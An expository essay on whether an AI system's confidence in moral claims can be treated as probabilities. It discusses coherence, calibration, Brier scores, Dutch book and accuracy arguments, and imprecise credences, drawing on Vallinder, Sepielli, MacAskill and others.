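# Probabilities for moral claims as a guide to AI action

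## What does it mean to give a moral claim a probability?

An AI system can answer a moral question with a verdict or with a degree of confidence. In a case adapted from *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, the owner of a pet that died of a preventable illness asks a friend whether acting differently could have saved it. The friend says no, to be kind. If someone then asks the AI whether that lie was wrong, it could answer "yes", or it could give a probability of 0.7 that the lie was wrong.

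Philosophers call such a number a credence, which is a degree of confidence in a claim on a scale from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). A moral credence is a credence in a moral claim, like the claim about the friend's lie, or in a moral theory, such as utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that the lie was wrong is as confident of that as they would be of drawing a red ball from an urn of seven red balls and three white ones.

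Vallinder (2018) offers one interpretation in *Bayesian Variations*. He treats a moral claim as the set of moral theories on which it is true, so the credence in the claim is the sum of the credences in those theories. Suppose that lying to a particular grieving person would do more good than harm. An AI might give 0.3 to a strict rule against lying, 0.4 to a view on which deceiving a grieving person fails to respect them, and 0.3 to utilitarianism. The lie is wrong on the first two views but not on utilitarianism, so the AI's credence that it is wrong is 0.7.

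### What the uncertainty is about

Part of the doubt about the friend's lie may be empirical, such as whether the owner will hear the truth from the vet next week, or whether they could have coped with it. Someone could in principle find out the answers to these questions. Moral uncertainty is the uncertainty about what is right or good that would remain if one knew all the non-moral facts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Alice, who has £20. She can spend it on a pleasant restaurant meal or on four insecticide-treated bed nets, which would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows everything relevant about what the money could do, but she doesn't know whether she is obliged to give it away. She is unsure how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, and learning more about malaria would not resolve that.

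A single probability does not distinguish uncertainty about the facts from uncertainty about morality. An AI could arrive at 0.7 because it is certain that kind lies are wrong if and only if they are discovered, and 70% confident that this one will be. It could also arrive at 0.7 when it knows exactly what will happen but is unsure how to weigh honesty against kindness. Calling the vet might resolve the first kind of uncertainty but would not help with the second.

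The probability also doesn't measure how bad the act is. An AI might be equally sure, at 0.95, that lying is wrong and that murder is wrong, and still think murder is far worse. MacAskill and colleagues call the degree of confidence "certitude" and the degree of wrongness or value "importance". The two can vary independently. For example, a person may have little confidence that an autonomous life has great intrinsic value, but a lot of confidence that bodily pleasure has a moderate amount. So a credence of 0.7 that a lie was wrong does not mean that the lie was "seventy per cent wrong" or only mildly wrong.

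Nor does it record how easily the confidence would shift. Someone who has barely thought about insects may give a very low credence to the claim that insects have moral rights. After a year of reading, the same person may have the same low credence, but by now it would take much more to move it. MacAskill and colleagues call this robustness. (The philosopher Michael Smith used the need for all these separate measures against the view that moral judgements are attitudes such as disapproval and not beliefs.)

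### The axioms and the rule for learning

Numbers between 0 and 1 are not yet probabilities. They have to fit together, and the usual statement of how they must fit comes from the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, who published it in 1933. In the version for sentences that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), there are three axioms:

1. No claim has a probability below zero: P(A) ≥ 0.
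2. A logical truth T has probability one: P(T) = 1.
3. If A and B are logically incompatible, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities: P(A ∨ B) = P(A) + P(B).

A set of credences is coherent if it agrees with these axioms. Let L be the claim that the friend's lie was wrong, and let P(L) = 0.7. The claims L and not-L are incompatible, and "L or not-L" is a logical truth, so the credence in not-L has to be 0.3. The AI may divide that 0.3 further, giving 0.2 to the claim that the lie was permissible but optional and 0.1 to the claim that the friend ought to have told it, as long as the two add up to 0.3. An AI that gave 0.7 to "the lie was wrong" and 0.5 to "the lie was not wrong" would be incoherent, whatever the truth about lying. An AI would also be incoherent if it were more confident that all lies are wrong than that this lie was wrong.

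Learning calls for one more notion. The conditional probability of A given B is the share of B's probability that falls where A is also true:

P(A | B) = P(A ∧ B) / P(B), provided P(B) > 0.

Conditionalization is the Bayesian rule for revising credences. On learning E with certainty, and nothing else, the new credence in any claim A is the old credence in A given E:

P_new(A) = P(A | E).

Suppose the AI gives 0.4 to E, the claim that the owner will hear the truth from the vet, and 0.36 to the conjunction of E and L. Then P(L | E) = 0.36 / 0.4 = 0.9, so if the AI learns E, it should raise its probability for L from 0.7 to 0.9. If it learns instead that the owner will never find out, it should lower that probability to 0.34 / 0.6, or about 0.57. If E was the only fact in doubt, the remaining 0.1 probability that L is false after the AI learns E is purely moral uncertainty.

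Evidence often makes a learner more confident of E without making them certain. For such cases, Vallinder gives a generalization named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which averages the two conditional credences, weighted by the new credences in E and not-E. If a remark by the vet raises the credence in E from 0.4 to 0.8, the credence that the lie was wrong becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.57 × 0.2, or about 0.83.

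### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

The probability axioms assign 1 to logical truths and 0 to contradictions, but they don't determine an AI's initial credences in other claims. An AI with a credence of 0.99 that torture for fun is permissible, and 0.01 that it is not, is coherent. Explaining what is wrong with those credences requires a standard that depends on which claims are true, and two such standards are in common use.

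A thinker is well calibrated when their stated confidence matches the share of claims that prove true, so that about 70% of the claims they hold at 0.7 are true. Calibration is a property of sets of claims, so a single credence of 0.7 can't be calibrated or miscalibrated. People tend to be poorly calibrated. MacAskill and colleagues report that experimental subjects who say they are 98% certain of something are wrong about 30% of the time.

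Accuracy is the closeness of a credence to the truth value of the claim, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A common measure is the Brier score. In the form in which lower is better, it is the squared distance between the credence c and the truth value v:

Brier penalty = (c − v)².

If the lie was in fact wrong, a credence of 0.7 earns a penalty of (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it was not, the penalty is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. For a batch of claims one takes the average. (Vallinder turns the scale over, subtracting the squared distances from 1 so that higher is better; the ranking comes out the same.)

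Squaring the distance removes any incentive to exaggerate. An AI whose real credence is 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if it reports 0.7. If it reports 0.9 to sound decisive, it expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

Suppose there are ten logically unrelated claims, five of them true, and three ways of assigning credences to them. In all three, the credence in each claim and the credence in its negation add up to 1.

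| Credences in the ten claims | Coherent? | Calibrated? | Average Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 in all ten | Yes | No: 50% are true, where 90% should be | 0.41 |
| 0.5 in all ten | Yes | Yes | 0.25 |
| 0.9 in the five truths, 0.1 in the five falsehoods | Yes | Not quite: 100% and 0% are true | 0.01 |

The top row is coherent but badly calibrated. The middle row is perfectly calibrated, but its credences are useless for telling true claims from false ones. A model that answered every hard moral question with "it could go either way" might be similarly well calibrated, but nobody could check, because there is no agreed list of which moral claims are true.

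### Which kind of probability?

Few people object to saying that a candidate has an 83% chance of winning an election. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli observes in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty* that many more would object to saying that utilitarianism has a 35% chance of being true. Some of them object to the precision. That worry is fairly easy to answer, because a person can have an imprecise credence, which is represented by a set of probability functions instead of a single number. The set might contain all the functions that give utilitarianism a probability between 0.2 and 0.5. MacAskill and colleagues mostly use single numbers, but they add that the exact values don't matter.

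Other people object to any number between 0 and 1. They reason that utilitarianism has probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, so they don't see what 0.35 could measure. Appealing to the probability axioms doesn't meet this objection because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a function that assigns 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood satisfies them all. That function would be hopeless as an account of probability, since it rules out intermediate values, but a defender of moral probabilities still needs to explain what those values are.

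The probability of a basic moral claim can't be a physical chance. A radium atom has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year, and on the usual understanding that is a fact about the atom, independent of what anyone thinks. Sepielli calls probabilities of this sort modal chances, because they measure how possible something is. But on the standard view, basic moral claims are necessarily true or necessarily false. If it is wrong to deceive people merely to comfort them, it could not have been otherwise, and the modal chance that it is wrong is 1. Chances can instead be understood as the values to which a rational agent must be able to match its confidence. Sepielli thinks this may not help either, since it is arguably irrational to be less than certain of the correct moral theory.

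Frequencies can inform the probability that a particular act is wrong, but they can't supply one for a moral principle. Someone who believed that 70 per cent of lies told to spare feelings are wrong, and knew nothing special about the friend's lie, might well give a probability of 0.7 to the claim that it was wrong. But a moral principle determines which of those lies are wrong, and because the principle is timeless, there are no repeated trials in which to count how often it is true.

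Evidential probability, the degree to which the evidence supports a claim, is harder to rule out. It gives intermediate values only if evidence can support basic moral claims by degrees. On one well-known view it cannot, because gaining evidence means ruling out some of the ways the world might have been. A necessary truth holds in all of them, so its probability is 1 from the start and stays there. Sepielli notes this difficulty but does not pursue it. It seems less damaging than the other two difficulties, because the same reasoning would rule out evidence for an unproved conjecture in mathematics. Mathematicians plainly weigh such evidence, so this view of evidence may be mistaken.

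The simplest answer is that the probability of a moral claim is subjective, meaning that it is a person's level of confidence in the claim. People clearly have such levels of confidence. For example, someone may suspect that consequentialism (the view that only outcomes make acts right or wrong) is true without being sure, and be even less confident in utilitarianism, which is one form of it. Sepielli accepts this but thinks subjective probabilities are not enough for what people want moral probabilities to do.

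One use is in assigning blame. A Nazi who was very confident of the moral view behind his crimes is not excused by that confidence. Whether he is to blame seems to depend on whether the confidence was reasonable. The other use is in guiding action. Sepielli argues that when a person is certain that a promise binds her, she reasons from "if the promise binds me, I should keep it", not from "if I believe that the promise binds me, I should keep it". It would be odd if people who were less than certain had to examine their own minds and follow rules of the form "if my degree of belief is such-and-such, do this". The worry about grounding also applies to machines, because a training run could leave a model highly confident of almost anything, and its confidence alone would give nobody a reason to go along with it.

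What Sepielli wants, then, is something that stands to a credence of 0.7 as a plain assertion stands to a full belief. His answer turns on the difference between expressing a state of mind and reporting it. Someone who says "Warren will win" expresses a belief about the election. Someone who says "I believe that Warren will win" reports a belief, and so talks about himself. In the same way, "my credence that the lie was wrong is 0.7" is a report. To express that credence one says "there is a 0.7 probability that the lie was wrong", and following recent philosophers of language Sepielli calls the probability in such a sentence epistemic. It is no extra ingredient of the world alongside the friend, the owner and the lie. To mention it is to show one's uncertainty. And just as "Warren will win" can be false however firmly the speaker believes it, a claim about epistemic probability can be mistaken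 even though it faithfully expresses the speaker's credence. (MacAskill and colleagues use "epistemic credence" for something else, the credence that a person ought to have.)

He also gives examples of moral claims with intermediate epistemic probabilities. One is the claim that you ought to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill several people. One reason to think the push wrong is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect. If the doctrine is false, the case for pushing is stronger but still not conclusive, since the push might be wrong for some other reason, perhaps one to do with how the agent causes the death. This kind of reasoning is familiar to anyone who has argued about ethics, and it is hard to describe without something like degrees of probability.

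A sentence can express a credence without its truth depending on anyone's credences, but this still leaves open what its truth does depend on. Sepielli recognizes this problem. Every truth has probability 1 relative to all the facts, and a fair coin has a 90% probability of landing heads relative to some odd selection of them. Sensible values in between require a principled way to choose which facts count. For a coin, we can leave out facts about the future or physical details too small for anyone to see. Neither exclusion helps with fundamental moral truths, which have no dates and don't involve features too small to see. If people can know all these truths a priori, by thought alone, then all of them seem equally accessible, and it is unclear which to hold fixed while assessing the rest.

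Sepielli tentatively replies that some a priori knowledge is harder to get than other a priori knowledge. That is surely right. We can know both the sum of two and two and the product of two ten-digit numbers a priori, but the product is much harder to work out. To apply this point to ethics, one would have to explain how people come to know moral truths and which truths are easiest to learn that way, which Sepielli does not attempt. Until someone does, we can easily understand a moral credence as a degree of confidence, but it is much less clear what would make that degree the right one.

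In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic already wants Claude to recognise that it can try to have "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions". Whether a model could have such uncertainty matters in practice, because Anthropic uses the document in training and it directly shapes how the models behave.

When an AI gives a moral claim a probability, we can ask whether the number is coherent with the AI's other numbers, whether numbers like it are calibrated, and whether the AI should act on it. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Coherence is a fair demand only if moral confidence has to obey the probability axioms, and if moral judgements are not beliefs, there may be no such thing as moral confidence. Calibration depends on what could count as evidence about right and wrong, how reflection should change a credence, and whether anyone can score moral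 credences without known correct answers. Experiments are needed to find out whether today's language models have coherent moral credences at all. Acting on the numbers would require a rule for turning them into a choice and a reason to let an AI follow that rule.

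## Must confidence in moral claims obey the rules of probability?

Suppose an AI has a credence of 0.6 that eating meat is wrong and 0.6 that it is not. These add up to 1.2, which breaks the probability axioms. This gives the AI a reason to change its credences only if moral confidence ought to obey the axioms. Philosophers have argued that confidence about ordinary facts should obey them, using arguments from betting, accuracy, and the structure of people's preferences and comparisons. Vallinder applies each argument to moral claims. He assumes cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are beliefs that can be true or false, and leaves open whether the arguments work without it.

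### What moral credences are about

Probabilities are usually assigned to sets of possible worlds. The claim that it will rain tomorrow, for example, is the set of worlds in which it rains tomorrow. This doesn't work for basic moral claims, because they seem to be true in every possible world or in none. Two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way, and people use moral theories to judge what would have been right if things had gone differently. So if utilitarianism is true, it is true in all possible worlds, and it corresponds to the same set as the claim that two and two make four. If it is false, it corresponds to the empty set, as does every other false moral theory. Under the probability axioms, the set of all worlds has a probability of 1 and the empty set has a probability of 0, so on this approach nobody could coherently be unsure about a basic moral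 question.

The same difficulty arises for people who are unsure of a logical truth. Some philosophers deal with it by adding impossible worlds, and others by attaching credences to sentences. Vallinder avoids it by treating a moral claim as a set of moral theories instead of a set of worlds. This requires a precise account of what a moral theory is, which he borrows from the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List.

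Their account starts with choice contexts. One context, K, might be the choice between steak and lentils for dinner. A theory's verdicts form a function D, which maps each context to the set of permissible options in it. But a theory should also explain why those options are permissible, and two theories can have the same verdicts for different reasons. Dietrich and List therefore derive the verdicts from what they call a reasons structure. It consists of a function N, which picks out the properties that matter morally in each context, and a relation ≽, which ranks bundles of those properties. If [K] is the set of options, and N(x, K) is the set of morally relevant properties that option x has, then

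D(K) = {x ∈ [K] : N(x, K) ≽ N(y, K) for all y ∈ [K]}.

In words, an option is permissible if its relevant properties rank at least as high as those of every alternative. Suppose a steak gives the diner 4 units of pleasure but caused a cow 10 units of suffering, lentils give the diner 3 units of pleasure, and higher totals rank above lower ones. If everyone's pleasure and suffering matter, including the cow's, the steak scores −6 and the lentils 3, so only the lentils are permissible. If only human pleasure matters, the steak scores 4 and the lentils 3, so only the steak is permissible. The two theories rank totals in the same way and differ only in N, the properties they treat as relevant.

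To bring in uncertainty about facts, Vallinder pairs each reasons structure with a possible world. "This steak dinner was wrong" might hold only in pairs where the cow suffered and its suffering matters. Whether a purely moral claim holds in a pair depends only on the reasons structure. An AI can then give different credences to different false theories, and it makes sense to ask whether those credences have to be coherent.

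### Bets on right and wrong

If an AI has a credence of 0.6 in a claim, £0.60 looks like a fair price for a bet that pays £1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. So the AI with the two credences of 0.6 should accept both of these bets:

| | Bet that eating meat is wrong (price £0.60) | Bet that it is not wrong (price £0.60) | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating meat is wrong | Pays £1.00 | Pays nothing | Loses £0.20 |
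| Eating meat is not wrong | Pays nothing | Pays £1.00 | Loses £0.20 |

The AI pays £1.20 and gets back £1.00 whatever the truth about meat. A set of bets that is sure to lose money is called a Dutch book. If the AI's credences had added up to 0.8, a bookmaker could have guaranteed a profit by buying the two bets from it instead of selling them. It is a theorem that anyone whose betting prices break the probability axioms is open to a Dutch book, and that anyone whose prices obey them is not. The combination guarantees a loss even though each bet on its own has an expected value of zero by the AI's own credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows that the individual bets behind each of the axioms also have an expected value of zero.

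An obvious objection is that hardly anyone meets a bookmaker who knows their credences, and that losing money is a practical misfortune, not a fault in one's beliefs. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, agrees that the money is irrelevant. He says that a credence "sanctions" certain bets as fair, even if the person would never place them. If someone's beliefs sanction a set of bets that anyone could see in advance must lose, something is wrong with the beliefs. He adds that this argument is not a conclusive proof, but makes the axioms plausible by connecting them to what people already think about fair bets.

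This helps with the question of how anyone could settle a bet about meat. Vallinder points out that many factual bets can't be settled either, such as a bet about how fast the universe will be expanding after all intelligent life has died out. If a bet must be able to pay out at least in principle, he says, we can imagine that God is about to reveal whether the moral claim is true. On Christensen's reading even this seems unnecessary, because the argument depends only on which prices the credences make fair.

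A more awkward problem is that the value of money may itself depend on which moral theory is true. Suppose an AI has a credence of 0.5 that eating meat is wrong, and that an extra pound matters three times as much if it is wrong as if it is not. The AI would then pay up to £0.75 for a bet that pays £1 if eating meat is wrong, because a £0.25 gain at triple value offsets a £0.75 loss at ordinary value, so the price no longer reveals its credence. Vallinder avoids this by using the "simple agent" from Christensen's later work, who cares only about money and values every pound equally. If a simple agent's credences sanction a sure loss, the fault can't lie in unusual values, and the same credences would be just as faulty in anyone else.

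But a simple agent who has moral beliefs ignores them when betting, and some philosophers think this is irrational. Vallinder replies that a person can have moral beliefs and still put self-interest first without being irrational in the relevant sense. He accepts that anyone who disagrees will find the argument weaker. The argument also assumes that people price bets in the standard way. Pruss describes an agent with inconsistent credences who values gambles by a different mathematical rule and so escapes every Dutch book. The AI with two credences of 0.6 could do something similar by refusing to pay £1.20 for the pair, but its credences would then be oddly related to what it thinks the bets are worth.

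### When is a loss sure?

The Dutch book argument runs into trouble here because moral truths are necessary. Suppose that utilitarianism is true, and therefore true in every possible world. An AI with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism would consider it fair to sell, for £0.60, a bet that pays £1 if utilitarianism is true. It would lose £0.40 in every possible world. If that made its credence irrational, the argument would require everyone to be certain of the correct moral theory, however little they knew about ethics. That requirement is unreasonable, and the same problem arises outside ethics. Water is necessarily H2O, but someone who bet against that in the early nineteenth century could have been rational but ignorant of chemistry.

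Vallinder turns to an account of sure loss that Mahtani models on logical consistency in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (2015). A set of sentences is logically consistent if we can give the non-logical words meanings that make all the sentences true, while words such as "all" and "not" keep their usual meanings. Similarly, Mahtani says that a set of bets makes a sure loss if it loses money under every interpretation of the non-logical words. We could interpret "utilitarianism is true" to mean that fish are pencils, and the AI that sold the bet would then make money, so its credence of 0.6 is coherent. But however we interpret "eating meat is wrong", exactly one of that sentence and its negation is true, so the AI that paid £1.20 for the two bets loses £0.20 under every interpretation.

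Pust, in *Dutch Books and Logical Form*, objects that Mahtani's test is too lenient. One of his examples is that if an act is obligatory, then it is permissible. This is not a truth of ordinary predicate logic, because it can be false if we reinterpret "obligatory" as "red" and "permissible" as "square". An AI could therefore have a credence of 0.9 that giving to charity is obligatory and 0.2 that it is permissible, and still pass the test. Pust thinks that such a thinker is plainly incoherent. He proposes that a Dutch book should reveal any failure of rationality that one can detect with no empirical information beyond the thinker's credences.

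This proposal may be too strict for moral claims. Many philosophers believe we can know basic moral truths a priori. If they are right, it seems a bookmaker could work out the correct moral theory without any empirical information and use it to win money from anyone who was less than certain of it. That would bring back the demand for certainty that Vallinder was trying to avoid.

The Dietrich-List framework suggests a middle course: call a loss sure if it occurs on every moral theory in the set. In that framework it is natural to call an act obligatory when it is the only permissible option, so no theory in the set makes an act obligatory but not permissible. The AI with the odd views about charity then faces a sure loss, without any requirement of certainty about utilitarianism. However, someone has to decide which theories go into the set. Some philosophers believe in genuine moral dilemmas,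 in which a person is obliged to do each of two incompatible things, and so is obliged to do something that is also forbidden. They would say that the set leaves out the true moral theory.

Mahtani herself came to think that this kind of problem prevents Dutch book theorems, and the corresponding theorems about accuracy, from justifying any principle of rationality. In *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems* she argues that a "guaranteed" loss could mean a loss in all metaphysically possible worlds, in all worlds that are possible for all the agent knows, under all interpretations, or in many other sets of cases. Different people count as irrational on each reading. If we choose a reading because it gives the verdicts we already find plausible, we can't then use it to persuade anyone who doubts those verdicts.

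She is right that the theorem doesn't determine which claims deserve certainty. But this matters much less for the AI that is 60% confident in both a claim and its negation. Its bets lose in every possible world, in every world consistent with what it knows, and under every interpretation. Anyone defending those credences would have to reject all the usual ways of understanding "not" or deny that there is anything wrong with treating bets that are sure to lose as fair. The argument works well against clear logical conflicts like this one, but poorly where people disagree about which moral claims are true by definition.

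### Accuracy

The argument from accuracy, which doesn't involve money, starts from the idea that credences should be as close as possible to the truth, as measured by something like the Brier penalty. Suppose the AI has a credence of 0.6 that eating meat is wrong and 0.6 that it is not. If eating meat is wrong, the total penalty is (0.6 − 1)² + (0.6 − 0)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If it is not wrong, the terms swap and the total is the same. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have a total penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in both cases. So the AI can tell that they would be more accurate without knowing anything about the ethics of eating meat.

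A graph shows why, with the credence in "eating meat is wrong" on one axis and the credence in its negation on the other. The truth is at either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the coherent pairs of credences lie on the line between them. The AI's credences are at (0.6, 0.6), off the line. By Pythagoras' theorem, moving to the nearest point on the line, (0.5, 0.5), brings the AI closer to both ends. The squared distance to each end falls from 0.52 to 0.50, and the difference of 0.02 is the squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to the line.

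Vallinder cites a 2009 theorem by Predd and colleagues that extends the result from the Brier penalty to every "strictly proper" measure of accuracy. A measure is strictly proper if a person with coherent credences always expects them to be more accurate than any others. On any such measure, every incoherent set of credences is less accurate than some coherent set, whatever the truth turns out to be. No alternative to a coherent set is at least as accurate in every case.

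The restriction to strictly proper measures matters because the argument would fail if we used the plain distance instead of its square. The AI's credences of 0.6 would then have a total penalty of 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, and so would credences of 0.5. But there is a good reason to reject plain distance, and it applies to moral claims as much as to any others. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in a claim would expect a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for that credence, and only 0.3 for a credence of 1, so they would expect to become more accurate by pretending to be certain.

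The objection about necessary truths has a counterpart here. If utilitarianism is true in every possible world, then complete certainty in it has a penalty of zero in every possible world. That makes certainty more accurate than any other attitude, including the coherent ones, so the argument seems to prove that everyone should be certain of the correct theory. Vallinder replies that false moral theories are still epistemically possible, meaning that a person can't rule them out, and that we should compare accuracy across those possibilities too. If utilitarianism is false, certainty in it has the worst possible penalty, so certainty is no longer more accurate than uncertainty in every case.

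This seems the right reply, although we again have to decide which possibilities to count. One might also doubt that accuracy is all that matters. Perhaps beliefs should be in proportion to the evidence even when this makes them less accurate. Defenders of the argument try to show that following the evidence is a way of being accurate. Vallinder sees no special reason to expect this to fail for moral beliefs, and neither the subject matter nor the importance of a moral claim seems to be such a reason.

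The argument shows that the AI should not keep both credences at 0.6, but not which credences should replace them. If the AI has thought carefully about why eating meat might be wrong, and its credence in the negation is a mistake, the sensible correction is to keep the first credence at 0.6 and lower its credence in the negation to 0.4. These credences have a penalty of 0.32 if eating meat is wrong, but 0.72 if it is not, which is worse than the original penalty of 0.52. Only credences very close to 0.5 are sure to reduce the penalty, and the AI's reasons may not support them.

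### From preferences to probabilities

Another family of arguments uses representation theorems. The best-known kind shows that if a person's preferences satisfy certain conditions, the person acts as though they had coherent credences, assigned a value to each outcome, and always chose the option with the highest expected value. One condition is transitivity, which requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C as well. Proponents argue that if reason requires people to satisfy these conditions, it also requires coherent credences.

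Preferences are a poor guide to moral beliefs. Someone who spends £20 on dinner instead of giving it to charity may simply not care much about morality. The philosopher Stefan Riedener therefore starts from judgements about which options are morally better, given the person's uncertainty about what is valuable. To separate credences from values, he also uses judgements about imaginary cases. Suppose an AI judges two options equally good, and would also judge them equally good in an imaginary case where one theory of value had a probability of 0.2 and another had a probability of 0.8. If the options differ in value according to the theories, this suggests that the AI's actual credences are 0.2 and 0.8. The method would be circular if the probabilities in the imaginary cases were the AI's own credences, so Riedener suggests imagining that God chose the true theory with a randomising device.

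Vallinder's main objection is that this approach only works if all the theories can be compared. To find an option's expected value, one multiplies its value on each theory by the credence in that theory and adds the results. The sum means nothing unless a difference in value on one theory has a definite size relative to a difference on another. On some theories, even the differences within the theory have no definite size. On Kant's view, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help a stranger, but it makes little sense to ask whether the gap between murder and lying is bigger than the gap between lying and not helping. We could score the three wrongs at 3, 2 and 1, or at 100, 2 and 1, and represent the view equally well.

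Theories with values that can't be traded off against each other also fail Riedener's conditions. Someone might think that no amount of beauty is better than, worse than or equal to a given amount of pleasure. So the argument applies only to people who give no credence to several of the most prominent moral theories. One could use a different argument for everyone else, but it would probably cover these people too, and then the theorem would add nothing. Riedener's argument also proves more than is needed, since it requires people to maximise expected moral value as well as to have coherent credences. Many people who accept coherence reject maximising expected moral value.

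Many committed defenders of coherence take this kind of argument more seriously than the others. Vallinder notes that anyone who accepts the axioms only because of such arguments has less reason to apply them to morality.

### Comparing confidence, and doing without exact numbers

A different kind of representation theorem avoids values entirely. It starts from comparisons of confidence, such as being at least as confident that torture is wrong as that eating meat is wrong. In 1931 the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed four conditions on these comparisons:

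1. If someone is at least as confident of A as of B, and of B as of C, they are at least as confident of A as of C.
2. For any two claims, they are at least as confident of one as of the other.
3. If A and B are both incompatible with C, adding "or C" to each does not change how they compare.
4. Nothing is more probable than a logical truth or less probable than a contradiction.

De Finetti thought that some probability function would match any comparisons that satisfied these conditions, but Kraft and colleagues found a counterexample in 1959. A few years later Dana Scott proved that a stronger condition guarantees a match when the number of possibilities is finite. Take two equally long lists of claims that contain the same number of truths however things turn out, and pair the claims in order. If someone is at least as confident of the first list's claim as of the second's in every pair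 before the last, then in the last pair they must be at least as confident of the second list's claim. Otherwise they would favour the first list overall, even though it can't contain more truths.

The second condition is the one that causes trouble for moral claims. An AI may have no answer when asked whether it is more confident that eating meat is wrong or that breaking a promise to someone who has died is wrong, and this hardly seems irrational. Vallinder thinks moral evidence may make such gaps more common. Physicists can measure Planck's constant to at least ten significant figures, but if well-being and equality both matter, nobody is likely to learn the exchange rate between them with anything like that precision.

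He therefore replaces the second condition with a weaker one. The AI doesn't have to compare every pair of claims, but it must be possible to fill in the missing comparisons without breaking the other rules. Given some technical assumptions about the range of claims, it then follows from a theorem by Richard Bradley that a set of probability functions, rather than a single one, can represent the AI's confidence. The AI is at least as confident of A as of B exactly when every function in the set gives A at least as high a probability as B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares such a set to a committee whose members each have precise opinions.

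Suppose three functions in the set give "eating meat is wrong" the probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and give the claim about the promise 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The functions rank the two claims differently, so the AI has no view about which is more probable. But each function must still obey the axioms. A function that gives 0.7 to "eating meat is wrong" has to give 0.3 to its negation, and no function can give 0.6 to both a claim and its negation.

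After discussing the theorems about comparative confidence, Vallinder says they make a strong case that reason permits precise moral credences and requires imprecise ones. In the next chapter he says more cautiously that he has "at best established imprecise probabilism" and that precise credences are often permissible. These claims are consistent if we count a single probability function as a set with one member. Reason then requires at most that some set of coherent probability functions match the AI's comparisons of confidence. An AI therefore breaks no rule by giving "eating meat is wrong" a probability of 0.62 or by declining to give an exact probability.

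There are reasons not to demand imprecise credences whenever the evidence is thin. Vallinder shows elsewhere in his thesis that, on one natural version of this demand, a person's credences in many claims would barely change no matter how much evidence they received. The demand is also in some tension with the argument from accuracy, since some philosophers claim that no reasonable measure of accuracy can favour imprecise credences. Others have proposed measures that do, and Vallinder leaves the question open.

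### Can people reason about morality without credences?

All of these arguments take for granted that people have degrees of moral confidence. Nissan-Rozen, in *Reasoning with Comparative Moral Judgements*, argues that without them moral reasoning would be impossible. He begins with three claims about runaway trolleys:

- S: It is permissible to pull a switch that sends a trolley away from five people and towards one.
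- F: It is impermissible to push a large man off a bridge to stop a trolley that would kill five people.
- N: There is no morally significant difference between the two cases.

The three claims can't all be true. Nissan-Rozen reports that about 70% of people accept both S and F. He himself still finds all three claims plausible after reading and thinking about them for a long time. If moral judgements were all-or-nothing beliefs, he would be contradicting himself. With credences, he doesn't have to be:

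| Which claims are true | Credence |
|---|---|
| S and F, but not N | 1/3 |
| S and N, but not F | 1/3 |
| F and N, but not S | 1/3 |
| All three | 0 |

He has a credence of 1/3 in each of three possibilities, and each claim is true in two of them, so his credence in each claim is 2/3. He is like someone who thinks each ticket in a lottery will probably lose, while knowing that one of them will win. At most two of the claims can be true, so coherence requires that the three credences add up to no more than 2. An AI that was 80% confident of each claim would be incoherent.

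Nissan-Rozen doesn't regard this as decisive, and some philosophers deny that a rational person's all-or-nothing beliefs must always be consistent. His main argument concerns how people change their minds. Suppose that an AI without credences is considering what to tell a grieving friend. It judges that telling the truth is better than saying nothing, and that saying nothing is better than a kind lie. Then an argument convinces it that the kind lie is better than the truth. It has to change its ranking somehow, and Nissan-Rozen proposes three conditions on how it does so:

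1. Stability: accepting a judgement that it already holds changes nothing.
2. Respectfulness: the new ranking includes the judgement it has just accepted.
3. Commutativity: if two new judgements are consistent with each other, it ends up with the same ranking whichever comes first.

No rule for revising rankings can meet all three. Let X be the ranking that the AI adopts after accepting that the lie is better than the truth. Suppose that it also hears an argument that the truth is better than silence. If it hears this argument first, its ranking stays the same, because it already agrees, and the argument about the lie then takes it to X. If it hears this argument second, it moves from X to a ranking that puts the truth above silence. The order can't matter, so that ranking must also be X. By the same reasoning, if the extra argument is that silence is better than the lie, X must put silence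 above the lie. X would then put the truth above silence, silence above the lie, and the lie above the truth, which is impossible because a ranking can't contain a cycle.

So an AI with only all-or-nothing rankings would sometimes reach different moral conclusions depending on the order in which it heard the same arguments. Nissan-Rozen takes this to show that moral reasoning requires credences. The proof doesn't quite establish that, because it assumes that the AI revises its view using only its current ranking and the new judgement. An AI that remembered all the arguments could reconsider them together each time, so their order need not matter. It would probably need some sense of how strong each argument was to weigh them against each other, but those degrees of strength would not have to obey the probability axioms. Nissan-Rozen assumes without argument that moral credences should obey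 these axioms.

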